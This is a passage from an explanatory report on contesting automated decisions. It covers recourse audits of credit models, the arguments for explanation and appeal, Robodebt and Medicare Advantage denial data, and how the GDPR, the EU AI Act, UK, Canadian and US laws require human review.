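1. The auditor lists the changes a person could make to each fact the model uses, including any knock-on changes. Age can only increase, for example, and two more years of account history also make the customer two years older.
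2. The auditor works out every combination of facts that the person could reach through those changes.
3. The auditor runs the model on each combination. If any of them produces an approval, the person has recourse. If none does, the prediction is fixed and the auditor flags it.

If there are too many combinations to try them all and none of those tried produces an approval, the procedure gives no verdict, which is safer than guessing.

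Kothari and colleagues give an example with 150 borrowers and a model that uses only two facts: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. The most accurate model denies only the 42 people to whom both apply. Nobody can become younger or undo an earlier application, so those 42 have no recourse, and the model permanently excludes the 15 of them who repaid their loans.

They then tested three kinds of model on three sets of consumer credit data. Depending on the model and data set, between 0.2% and 31.3% of the people refused had no recourse. On the home-equity credit data, two models were about equally accurate, but one left 22% of the people it rejected without recourse and the other left 31%. A lender could have given some applicants recourse by choosing the first model.

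The study also found that software for suggesting recourse often recommends impossible changes. For one of the models on the home-equity data, a widely used tool called DiCE gave 42% of refused applicants advice that broke the constraints. An example of such advice would be to lengthen a credit history without getting older. When the checks covered only simple constraints, about 99% of the people refused by another model appeared to have recourse, although 22% had none.

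Kothari and colleagues' method works only when each fact takes one of a limited set of values. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) extends it to any dataset by testing a sample of the combinations a person could reach, which gives a statistical guarantee instead of a proof. Checking existing customers one by one can also miss groups who haven't applied yet. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead search for ranges of characteristics in which everyone gets a prediction they can't change. Their method covers only linear models, which add up weighted facts, but an auditor can use it before launch and without anybody's personal data. As an example of the harm they want to prevent, they cite a British model for allocating donated livers, which reportedly excluded all young patients, however ill they were.

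Fixed predictions, which a person cannot change, are sometimes appropriate. Kothari and colleagues note that a system that removes malicious posts should be hard to get around. A model that passes a test for fixed predictions may still be unfair to some people, because the auditor lists only limits that apply to everyone, such as ageing, and an individual may face many more. A change that is possible in principle may also cost more than the applicant earns.

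When an applicant can't change the facts behind a refusal, such as their age or history, an insurer or lender has good reason to pass the decision to a person. The applicant can only ask the organisation to reconsider how it uses those facts. The reviewer therefore needs authority to override the model, because checking the same facts again would produce the same refusal.

### Two arguments for giving people an answer

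The practical argument is that appeals correct errors:

1. Software makes some mistakes that it cannot detect.
2. The person affected often knows facts that would expose the mistake, and has a reason to bring them forward.
3. A reviewer who hears those facts will correct more mistakes than the reviewer introduces, and the benefit will exceed the cost.
4. Without an explanation and an appeal, those facts are unlikely to reach anyone who can act on them.

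An organisation that automates decisions without offering an explanation or an appeal will therefore leave in place mistakes it could have corrected at a reasonable cost. Each premise is empirical, so evidence could defeat the argument. It fails if customers have nothing to add or if reviewers are careless.

The other argument is that people are owed an answer even when the decision is right:

1. Refusing someone money or housing on which they depend is an exercise of power over them.
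2. Whoever exercises that kind of power owes the other person reasons, and a chance to reply to them.
3. Someone has to stand behind the reasons and be willing to reconsider them. Software can produce a text, but it can't take responsibility for it.

*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* argues that a person must be answerable for the decision. It draws on the legal scholars Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's idea that people who judge others should themselves be open to being judged. A human official could one day be the claimant, but software will never need a benefit or fear losing one. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this matters even if it doesn't make decisions more accurate.

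The second premise is the easiest to dispute. A shop doesn't owe anyone reasons for not stocking a brand of tea. But an insurer has taken the householder's money in return for a promise to pay covered claims, and if it refuses a claim without giving reasons, it alone decides whether it has kept that promise. The duty to give reasons is weaker where the organisation has promised nothing and the person can easily go elsewhere.

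In a hypothetical contract from the same chapter, a state offers disability claimants an extra $20 a month if they let software monitor their social media and stop their benefits, without appeal, once it classifies them as fit to work. If appeals only correct errors, a well-informed claimant could reasonably sell the right to one at a high enough price, but if people are owed an answer, the state shouldn't make the offer. The chapter argues that courts should refuse to enforce such deals, partly because the people who most need the $20 are the most likely to accept.

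### The balancing test in Mathews v. Eldridge

An organisation still has to decide how much procedure each decision needs. The US Supreme Court set out a method in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), reprinted in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976).

George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 the state agency that monitored his condition sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him that it thought his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited more evidence. Eldridge disputed one point and replied that the agency already had enough evidence. His benefits stopped, and he sued, arguing that he was entitled to a hearing before they were cut off.

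The Court ruled against him by six votes to two, after weighing three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much extra safeguards would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the extra procedure would require

On the private interest, the Court thought a disabled worker would probably need the money less than a welfare recipient, because disability benefits didn't depend on poverty. A worker who won an appeal would also receive full back payment. On the risk of error, the Court considered doctors' reports more reliable than the disputed testimony common in welfare cases. It also expected hearings on demand to be expensive, since most people would ask for one if their benefits continued until the hearing.

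The test resembles the threshold for a single decision, except that it counts the loss to the person affected. Suppose a £20 review would reduce the chance of a wrong refusal from 2% to 1%, and a wrong refusal costs the householder £5,000. The review is worth £50 per refusal, which is more than it costs. If the insurer counted only its own £400 loss, the review would be worth £4 and the insurer would skip it.

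But back payment doesn't undo all the harm. Justice Brennan pointed out in his dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after the benefits stopped. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* adds that courts applying the test have often ignored how a shortened procedure affects a claimant's dignity, which has no obvious place among the three factors.

The ruling gives less support to full automation than its result suggests. Eldridge received a warning, reasons and time to reply before he lost anything, and his representative could see the whole file. The Court relied on these safeguards when it held that he didn't also need a hearing beforehand. The constitutional rule also binds only government, so a private insurer that used the method would do so by choice.

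### Robodebt

Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people, although they always had a right of appeal. Centrelink, the agency that pays social security benefits, began the scheme in 2015 and greatly expanded it in 2016.

Benefits in Australia depend on how much a person earns in each fortnight, but the tax office holds annual figures. The software divided a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. If the reported income was lower, the difference counted as evidence of an overpayment.

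Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's income over 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, although the student owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer only for people with steady earnings, and people who move on and off benefits rarely have steady earnings.

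Before Robodebt, an official who saw a mismatch would usually look for payslips before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, sometimes with payslips several years old from employers that no longer existed. If they couldn't find the payslips or didn't reply, the system used their averaged income. Early letters left out the telephone number of the team handling the reviews, and some people learned of the debt only when a debt collector contacted them.

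The appeals that did take place often succeeded. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish those rulings, and the government didn't challenge them. An appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the government carried on using averages for everybody else.

In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that one such debt, claimed from Deanna Amato, was unlawful. It later agreed to repay the money it had collected on such debts, about A$751 million from 381,000 people. A settlement in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

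A Royal Commission led by the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law, but the proposal put to cabinet the next year indicated that no new legislation was needed. The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices. It also found that the scheme, which ministers had expected to save billions, had cost about A$565 million more than it saved. Its 57 recommendations included a clear route to review for anyone affected by an automated decision, a plain-language explanation of the process, and independent scrutiny of the rules in the software.

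Human review of each debt before the letter went out would have stopped Robodebt only if the reviewers could question the method. A reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have found no error, because A$13,000 divided by 26 is A$500.

Michigan had a similar failure with a system called MIDAS, which accused people of unemployment benefit fraud. According to *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI*, the state charged more than 40,000 people and billed them about five times their original benefits. 93% of the charges later turned out to be wrong.

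### Medicare Advantage denials

More recent figures come from American health insurance. Medicare is the public programme for older and disabled people, and Medicare Advantage is the version run by private insurers. These insurers often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get approval before providing a treatment. The health policy organisation KFF published the latest figures in January 2026, in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*.

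In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests, 7.7% of the total. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those, or about 380,000. These patients may have waited for care while their appeals were decided.

UnitedHealth Group denied 12.8% of requests, while Elevance Health denied 4.2%. At Centene, 95.5% of appeals succeeded, compared with 51.0% at Kaiser, which, unusually for an insurer, generally runs its own hospitals. The figures don't separate automated denials from human ones, so they don't show whether software made the problem better or worse. KFF also points out that some denials may have been reversed because the original request lacked necessary documents. Such a denial could have been correct on the evidence available.

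### What a reversal rate can prove

People are more likely to appeal a denial when they have a strong case, so the 80% reversal rate among appealed denials is probably higher than the error rate among all denials.

Suppose people appeal 10% of denials and win 80% of the appeals. If every reversal corrects a real error, 8% of all denials were wrong. Another 2% were upheld on appeal and were presumably right. Nobody has reviewed the remaining 90%, so the error rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

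If people appeal a fraction a of denials and win a fraction r of those appeals, the error rate among denials lies between a × r and 1 − a × (1 − r). The same calculation for the real programmes gives equally wide ranges.

| Programme | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Lowest error rate | Highest error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
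| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |

The width of the range is always 1 − a, so it depends only on the share of people who appeal, and a lower reversal rate doesn't narrow it. Even the lowest figure in the range is too high if some reversals came from new documents.

A lawsuit filed against UnitedHealth in 2023 concerns an algorithm called nH Predict, which estimates how long patients will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that the insurer lost over 90% of appeals, and presented this as the algorithm's error rate. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, the error rate could still be almost anything, because so few patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions.

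The Supreme Court faced the same problem in Eldridge's case. According to the judgment on FindLaw, the reversal rates cited by the parties ranged from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on which decisions they counted. The Court treated the figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage.

An organisation that wants to know its error rate has to check some of the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose the insurer spends £8,000 reviewing a random 400 of its unappealed refusals and finds that 60 (15%) were wrong. Unappealed refusals make up 90% of the total, so this adds 13.5 percentage points to the 8% already known to be wrong, giving an overall error rate of 21.5%. Before the review, the true rate could have been anywhere from 8% to 98%. Allowing for chance in the sample, it probably lies between 18% and 25%.

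### What people want from a human reviewer

In a crowdsourced experiment, Yurrita Semperena, a researcher at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, studied how people judge the procedures used to make decisions about them. Explanations and appeals made automated decisions seem fairer to participants, but she found no evidence that human oversight did (*Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, dissertation, 2025).

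In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the person's role in automated decisions. They based the study on software that the city of Amsterdam had suggested for detecting illegal holiday rentals. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes, then showed 223 participants descriptions of a system that varied in three ways: whether software decided alone or with a person, whether it used fixed rules or probabilities, and whether its data were public.

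Only involving a person made a clear difference. Participants thought a person and software together were more able and benevolent than software alone, and further analysis suggested they also saw more integrity in the combination. Participants who saw more ability and integrity in the decision-maker judged the process to be fairer.

The studies may have reached different results because the human's role differed. In earlier studies that found no benefit, including one of Yurrita's own, the person supervised the software from a distance, in one case stepping in only when its confidence was low. Stepping in at low confidence may improve decisions without making customers feel better treated, since they don't see it happen. But the researchers measured what participants thought of a described process, and the participants faced no real fine. A reviewer who approves everything might earn the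 same ratings as a good one, so an organisation can't use these results as evidence about the quality of its reviews.

In the dissertation's interviews, people who wanted to contest a decision expected to work it out with others, such as officials who could discuss the case and third parties who could support them. For the householder, that would mean having a named person to telephone and permission for the plumber to speak to the insurer directly, neither of which an online form with a 500-character limit provides.

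### The case for a better machine decision

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four possible justifications for a right to have a person decide: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider harm to society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" instead. His examples include Flint, Michigan, which had an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement, which found far fewer defective pipes.

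Coglianese, in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, agrees with Huq and stresses that automated systems must be compared with human officials as they are. Officials can be biased and slow, their reasoning is often no easier to inspect than a model's, and many of their decisions come with no reasons. Huq argues that software may do more for claimants' dignity, because they don't have to describe their failings to a powerful stranger who may dislike them. Coglianese adds that people often choose automation over a human, as with eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool. Customers who use it are more inclined to use eBay again than those who never had a dispute.

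Much of this is persuasive. The criterion on explanation and appeal doesn't require a person to make every decision. An automated appeal is probably enough for a £15 dispute about a second-hand jacket. Huq's proposed right also includes due process, so a system that respected that right might well give reasons and let people correct factual errors.

But calibration is measured across a whole group of decisions. If the insurer's software is 98% confident in each of 10,000 refusals and 200 of them are wrong, it is perfectly calibrated, and a right to calibration alone would give none of the 200 wrongly refused customers grounds for complaint. To improve a system, somebody also has to discover that it is wrong, and Robodebt shows that the people who receive the bills are often the first to know. An organisation that removes appeals until its software improves loses one of its main sources of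 information for improving it.

People still disagree about whether a human must answer for a serious decision that software has made well. Evidence about accuracy can't settle this, because the argument that people are owed an answer doesn't depend on how accurate the software is.

### Appeal afterwards or review beforehand

Another objection is that a good appeal may serve people better than advance review of every refusal. Huq suggests that the question is when a human becomes involved, since people already help design and run automated systems. Judged by the numbers, a later appeal is often the better option.

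Of the same 10,000 refusals, 200 are wrong. If 40% of the wrongly refused customers appeal, but only 5% of those rightly refused, the insurer receives 80 appeals from the first group and 490 from the second. The software was right in only 86% of these 570 cases, compared with 98% overall. That is below the 92% threshold for reviewers who are right 97% of the time, so the appeals are worth reviewing even though the average refusal is not.

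| Policy | Cost of review | Refused customers left with a wrong decision |
|---|---|---|
| No review or appeal | £0 | 200 |
| Reviewers check every refusal | £200,000 | 300 |
| Reviewers hear appeals | £11,400 | 137 |

As with claims in general, checking every refusal produces the most errors. The appeal works because a customer's decision to object is evidence that the refusal may be wrong. This is true only if customers understand the reason for a refusal well enough to judge whether it is wrong, so the result also depends on the explanation. If wrongly and rightly refused customers were equally likely to appeal, the appealed cases would be no more doubtful than the rest.

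The table also applies only if every refusal can be fully reversed. Where the harm may be complete before anyone hears the appeal, as with hospital care, a person should decide before the refusal takes effect. Sometimes the organisation can delay the effect instead. An agency that proposes to stop a benefit can keep paying until it has heard the appeal, although some of the money will go to people who were not entitled to it.

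### When few people appeal

Even in that favourable example, 120 of the 200 wrongly refused customers never appeal. Critics can fairly say that appeals, like requests for review, mainly protect confident customers.

A low appeal rate doesn't show that people are content with the decisions. In Medicare Advantage, the share of denials appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health, and across all insurers it rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024. Patients' willingness to complain seems unlikely to differ twelvefold between companies, so the insurers' procedures and the help patients get from their doctors probably explain part of the gap. An organisation can increase appeals by including the reason and a reply slip in the refusal letter, accepting appeals by telephone, and letting a customer's doctor or plumber appeal for them.

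The insurer can also apply the result of each appeal to other customers' claims. Suppose a reviewer upholds an appeal because the software misread "joint failed" as a sign of gradual wear, and 90 of the 120 customers who didn't appeal were refused for the same reason. The insurer should find those 90 claims in its records, reopen them and pay them without waiting for the customers to write in.

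## Laws that require a human decision or review

Several laws require a person to make certain decisions or review them afterwards, though the law seldom requires an insurer to reopen claims that nobody appealed. Rules requiring human involvement are older than modern AI. France banned some fully automated decisions about people in 1978, and the European Union adopted a similar rule in 1995.

The cost of complying with a law that requires human review depends on whether the review comes before the decision or after it. In the example with 10,000 refusals, having reviewers check every refusal beforehand cost £200,000, while having them hear appeals cost £11,400. If the review comes only on appeal, the person who was refused also has to act first.

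### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main law on personal data. Its Article 22 applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for a person or affect them in a similarly significant way. Stopping a benefit has a legal effect. Refusing an insurance claim for a flooded kitchen would probably qualify too, but choosing which advertisement to show someone usually would not.

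GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* reproduces the three exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards
- the person has given explicit consent

Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Human review therefore happens only after the decision, and only on request. Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law and doesn't expressly require a human reviewer. This affects public benefits, because governments usually automate those decisions under a specific law. Decisions based on health, religion or other sensitive data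 also need either explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 of the GDPR was a ban or a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022), in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*, point out that the answer has far-reaching consequences for companies and the people affected. Under a ban, an insurer not covered by an exception would have to involve a person in every refusal, while under a right it could automate all refusals and wait for objections. The EU's Court of Justice has since treated Article 22 as a ban.

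Article 22 stops applying once a person takes a real part in the decision, but the regulation doesn't define how much involvement is enough. Guidelines from European regulators require that person to have the authority and competence to change the result, and to consider all the relevant data. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on every refusal would not meet that standard.

### Two rulings on credit checks

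Two companies could once try to avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them. One calculated a score, the other acted on it, and each could argue that the rule didn't apply to its part. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21).

A bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ after the German credit agency Schufa supplied a poor score. OQ asked Schufa what data it held and how it had calculated the score. Schufa explained its method only in outline and said that the lender made the decision. But according to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency would not have owed OQ an explanation, and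 the bank would not have had one to give.

The ruling also applies outside lending. If the insurer bought fraud scores from a supplier and the insurer's staff refused nearly every claim that scored above 80, the supplier's score could count as the decision, even though an employee signed the refusal letter.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, the Court ruled on how a company must explain an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that CK was entitled to learn which personal data the check had used and how, in terms an ordinary person could follow. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that a complex description of the algorithm alone is not enough. The Court suggested that a company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If the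 company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to an explanation.

A letter from the insurer listing the weights of 200 variables would fail this test. It would have a much better chance of passing if it stated that the plumber's report dated the leak to March, and that a leak beginning within 14 days of the claim would have been covered.

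### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a package of amendments to EU digital laws, proposed to turn Article 22 from a ban into a statement of when organisations may automate. It would also have let them rely on the contract exception even when a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions.

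Member state governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, mostly agreed with the critics about the structure. An early draft left the change out, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The April 2026 compromise keeps the ban but makes one exception easier to use. According to the Council's explanatory note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a recital would clarify that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if it isn't the only way to take the decision.

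At present, an insurer that could hire clerks to read claims has trouble arguing that it needs software to refuse them. The recital would strengthen that argument, and more customers would have their claims reviewed by a person only if they asked. A recital guides interpretation but is not itself binding, so the courts could still read the exception narrowly.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported that talks would begin only once the European Parliament had agreed its own. In November, the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) still described the package as a proposal. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original form.

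### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their use, regardless of how much a person is involved. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits, and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Home insurance claims are not on the list, so the provisions below do not help the householder with the burst pipe.

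Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to approve each decision. The Act comes closest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. The law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

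After a decision, Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions that a person made with the system's help. But it gives no right to have the decision changed, and it excludes systems that run critical infrastructure.

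None of this has much effect yet. Parliament approved a delay on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57 (Matheson, *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act*), and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. The duties for the listed high-risk uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so although it is not itself a design duty, it probably has little to apply to before December 2027.

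### The United Kingdom's move to review afterwards

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, then replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new Articles 22A to 22D have applied since 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive.

The trigger is similar: a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect, taken without meaningful human involvement. An organisation judging whether involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling. What has changed is the starting point. Organisations may now automate most of these decisions if they provide safeguards, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, calls "a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted by Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. The organisation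 must:

- give people information about the decisions it has taken about them
- let them make representations
- let them obtain human intervention
- let them contest the decision

The old restrictions still apply mainly to sensitive data. The imaginary insurer can automate its refusals of burst-pipe claims, provided a customer can reach a reviewer afterwards. But to automate the refusal of a travel claim based on the customer's medical records, it would need either explicit consent or a substantial public interest combined with a contract or legal authority.

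A British organisation can also avoid the safeguards by meaningfully involving a person from the start, so the definition of "meaningful" matters. According to an article published by the legal directory Chambers, an employer must ensure that the person can influence the decision before it takes effect and has authority to change the outcome. The ICO's draft impact assessment from May 2026 refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently. Ministers may define the term in secondary legislation, and Kennedys' *The UK DUA Act’s Reform Pillars* advises companies to watch for this.

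The ICO published *Automated decision-making, including profiling* as draft guidance for consultation in March 2026. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later that year, followed by a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's federal government regulates its own systems through the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to most federal institutions but not to private companies, and it exempts bodies that answer to Parliament, such as the Auditor General.

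Before using a system, an institution must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels.

| Level | Likely impact | Typical reversibility and duration | Who may take the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | Reversible and brief | Software |
| II | Moderate | Likely reversible and short-term | Software |
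| III | High | Difficult to reverse and ongoing | A person |
| IV | Very high | Irreversible and perpetual | A person |

At Levels III and IV, the process must also include specific points at which people can intervene. So human involvement comes before the decision takes effect, and the person affected doesn't have to request it. The directive separately requires institutions to tell people how to challenge a decision.

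This resembles the reversibility test in the criterion on downstream effects, but it applies to whole systems. A system that mostly makes small, reversible decisions might be rated Level II and still occasionally make one that ruins someone, and the rating alone would not require that case to go to a person.

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the rules cover systems that only assist an officer, even when the officer makes the final decision. Adding an employee therefore does not take a system out of scope, although it can under the GDPR.

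The directive also requires people to check the system itself. From Level II upwards, the institution must either have outside experts review the system before launch or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A Level III system needs approval from the institution's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. An expert who reviewed Robodebt's averaging method before launch would have been more likely to find the fault than an official checking a single debt.

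The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025. Its *Progress on AI in government* describes the changes as greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring.

### California's opt-out and its exception for appeals

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses already using the technology must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply when a business covered by the state's privacy law uses software to replace, or substantially replace, a person in a significant decision about lending and other financial services, housing, education, employment or healthcare. The regulator removed insurance from the list before adopting the rules, so they would not cover the householder either.

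A person takes the decision out of these rules only if that person:

- knows how to interpret the software's output
- reviews that output and any other relevant information
- has authority to make or change the decision

This standard is more exact than the GDPR's "based solely on automated processing". A manager who approves a list of rejected tenants without opening their files doesn't meet it.

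If the rules apply, the business must give notice beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request, and usually let people opt out. Someone who opts out has a person decide from the start. But the business can withhold the opt-out if it offers an appeal to a human reviewer who meets similar conditions and can overturn the decision. It must tell people how to appeal and let them submit supporting information. A separate exception covers some tools for hiring, admissions, pay and work assignments, if they function as intended and don't unlawfully discriminate.

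Businesses have a financial reason to offer an appeal instead of an opt-out. Suppose a lender receives 50,000 applications a year, and each manual decision or review costs $25. If 4% of applicants opt out, the lender pays for 2,000 manual decisions, or $50,000. If it offers an appeal instead, and 6% of the 10,000 applicants it refuses appeal, it pays for 600 reviews, or $15,000. But a refused rental applicant may lose the flat before anyone hears the appeal, and the exception doesn't require the landlord to keep it empty.

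### California's bill on dismissals

A separate California bill, SB 947, covers employers who discipline or dismiss workers. By early September 2026, the Legislature had passed it and sent it to Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a broader version the year before. If signed, it would apply from 1 July 2027, according to CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026).

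The bill would ban employers from relying solely on an automated system for these decisions. If an employer relied primarily on one, a person would have to investigate independently before the employer acts. According to an earlier analysis for the California Legislature, the reviewer would collect corroborating evidence such as managers' evaluations, the worker's own work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer could not corroborate the system's output, or the reviewer found it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer could not use it against the worker.

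Suppose software flags a warehouse worker for low productivity. In an ordinary review, a manager might confirm that the figures are below target. The bill would require the manager to look for evidence beyond those figures, and a colleague might then explain that the scanner was broken for a week. The bill would also give workers notice and access to data when an employer relies primarily on such a system. Of the measures considered here, the bill comes closest to prescribing how a reviewer must handle a case.

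### Colorado and the federal agencies

Colorado's broad 2024 AI law will never take effect because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start. The new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision about a consumer, a lower threshold than "solely". It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

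The law firm Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* lists transparency, notice, recordkeeping and human review as the new law's main subjects. The law gives consumers a right to human review and drops the wider risk-management duties that the 2024 version would have imposed. The state's attorney general must adopt disclosure rules by the day the law takes effect, so companies may have little time to adapt.

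American federal agencies follow a memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-21, issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies had a year to apply its minimum practices or stop using the system. These include:

- testing and an impact assessment before use
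- human oversight and intervention suited to the risk, by trained staff
- timely human review, where appropriate, and a chance to appeal negative effects

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a required practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and can exempt small pilots. A waiver for a whole benefits system could remove the appeal where people need it, so the protection depends heavily on how freely officials grant waivers.

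### How well the laws match the three criteria

These laws all focus mainly on a decision's effect on an individual, so they generally cover explanation and appeal better than reputational cost or unmodelled effects. Most provide for notice or an explanation, and most let a person ask for a human reviewer. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* addresses explanations that are too vague to contest, and California's rules address reviewers who lack the power to change a decision.

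These laws still leave gaps. Under the GDPR, a customer harmed by a decision that a person made with heavy help from software may have no right to a review. Laws that cover only listed uses leave some people out, including the householder in California and under the AI Act. The most serious gap is timing, because a right to human intervention after the decision doesn't stop the mould from spreading in the meantime. Only Canada's higher levels, the GDPR's ban where no exception applies, and California's bill on dismissals require a person's involvement before the decision by default.

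Wider effects get less attention, but some rules do cover them. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* counts effects on the rights, health and economic interests of whole communities, and on the sustainability of an ecosystem. M-25-21 includes effects on critical infrastructure. Article 15 of the AI Act requires makers of systems that keep learning to guard against feedback loops. *SCHUFA* deals with one link between systems, where one company's score is used in another company's decision.

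These provisions mostly concern how far an effect reaches. None of them requires a human decision on the grounds that an organisation can't predict how repairers, borrowers or rival firms will respond. The duty to prevent feedback loops applies to the system's design and doesn't require any decision to be passed to a reviewer. If five insurers used identical software and all refused the same customer, each could still comply with every rule here. Canada's expert review comes closest to filling this gap, because experts examine the system before people have begun to react to it.

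These laws barely mention reputation. Canada's directive aims to reduce risks to federal institutions as well as to clients, which could include loss of trust. The Government of Canada's *AI Project Support Toolkit* (2026) warns that poorly governed AI can lead to "reputational harm", but as a reason for good governance, not as a trigger for human review. The GDPR's recitals mention damage to the reputation of the person whose data an organisation holds, not to that of the organisation. Legislators have little reason to protect a company from bad publicity about its own decisions.

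Most of these rules probably would not have covered ANZ's automated emails about returning laptops either, because managers had already decided to cut the jobs. An organisation that complies with the law has therefore dealt with much of the criterion on explanation and appeal, but it has to write its own triggers for reputational cost and unmodelled effects. The table lists the legal triggers as of late 2026.

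| Law | Trigger | When the person comes in | What the person must be able to do | Main exceptions | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decision with a legal or similarly significant effect | Before, unless an exception applies; then afterwards on request | Intervene, hear the person's view and reconsider | Contract, authorising law, explicit consent | In force; amendments under negotiation |
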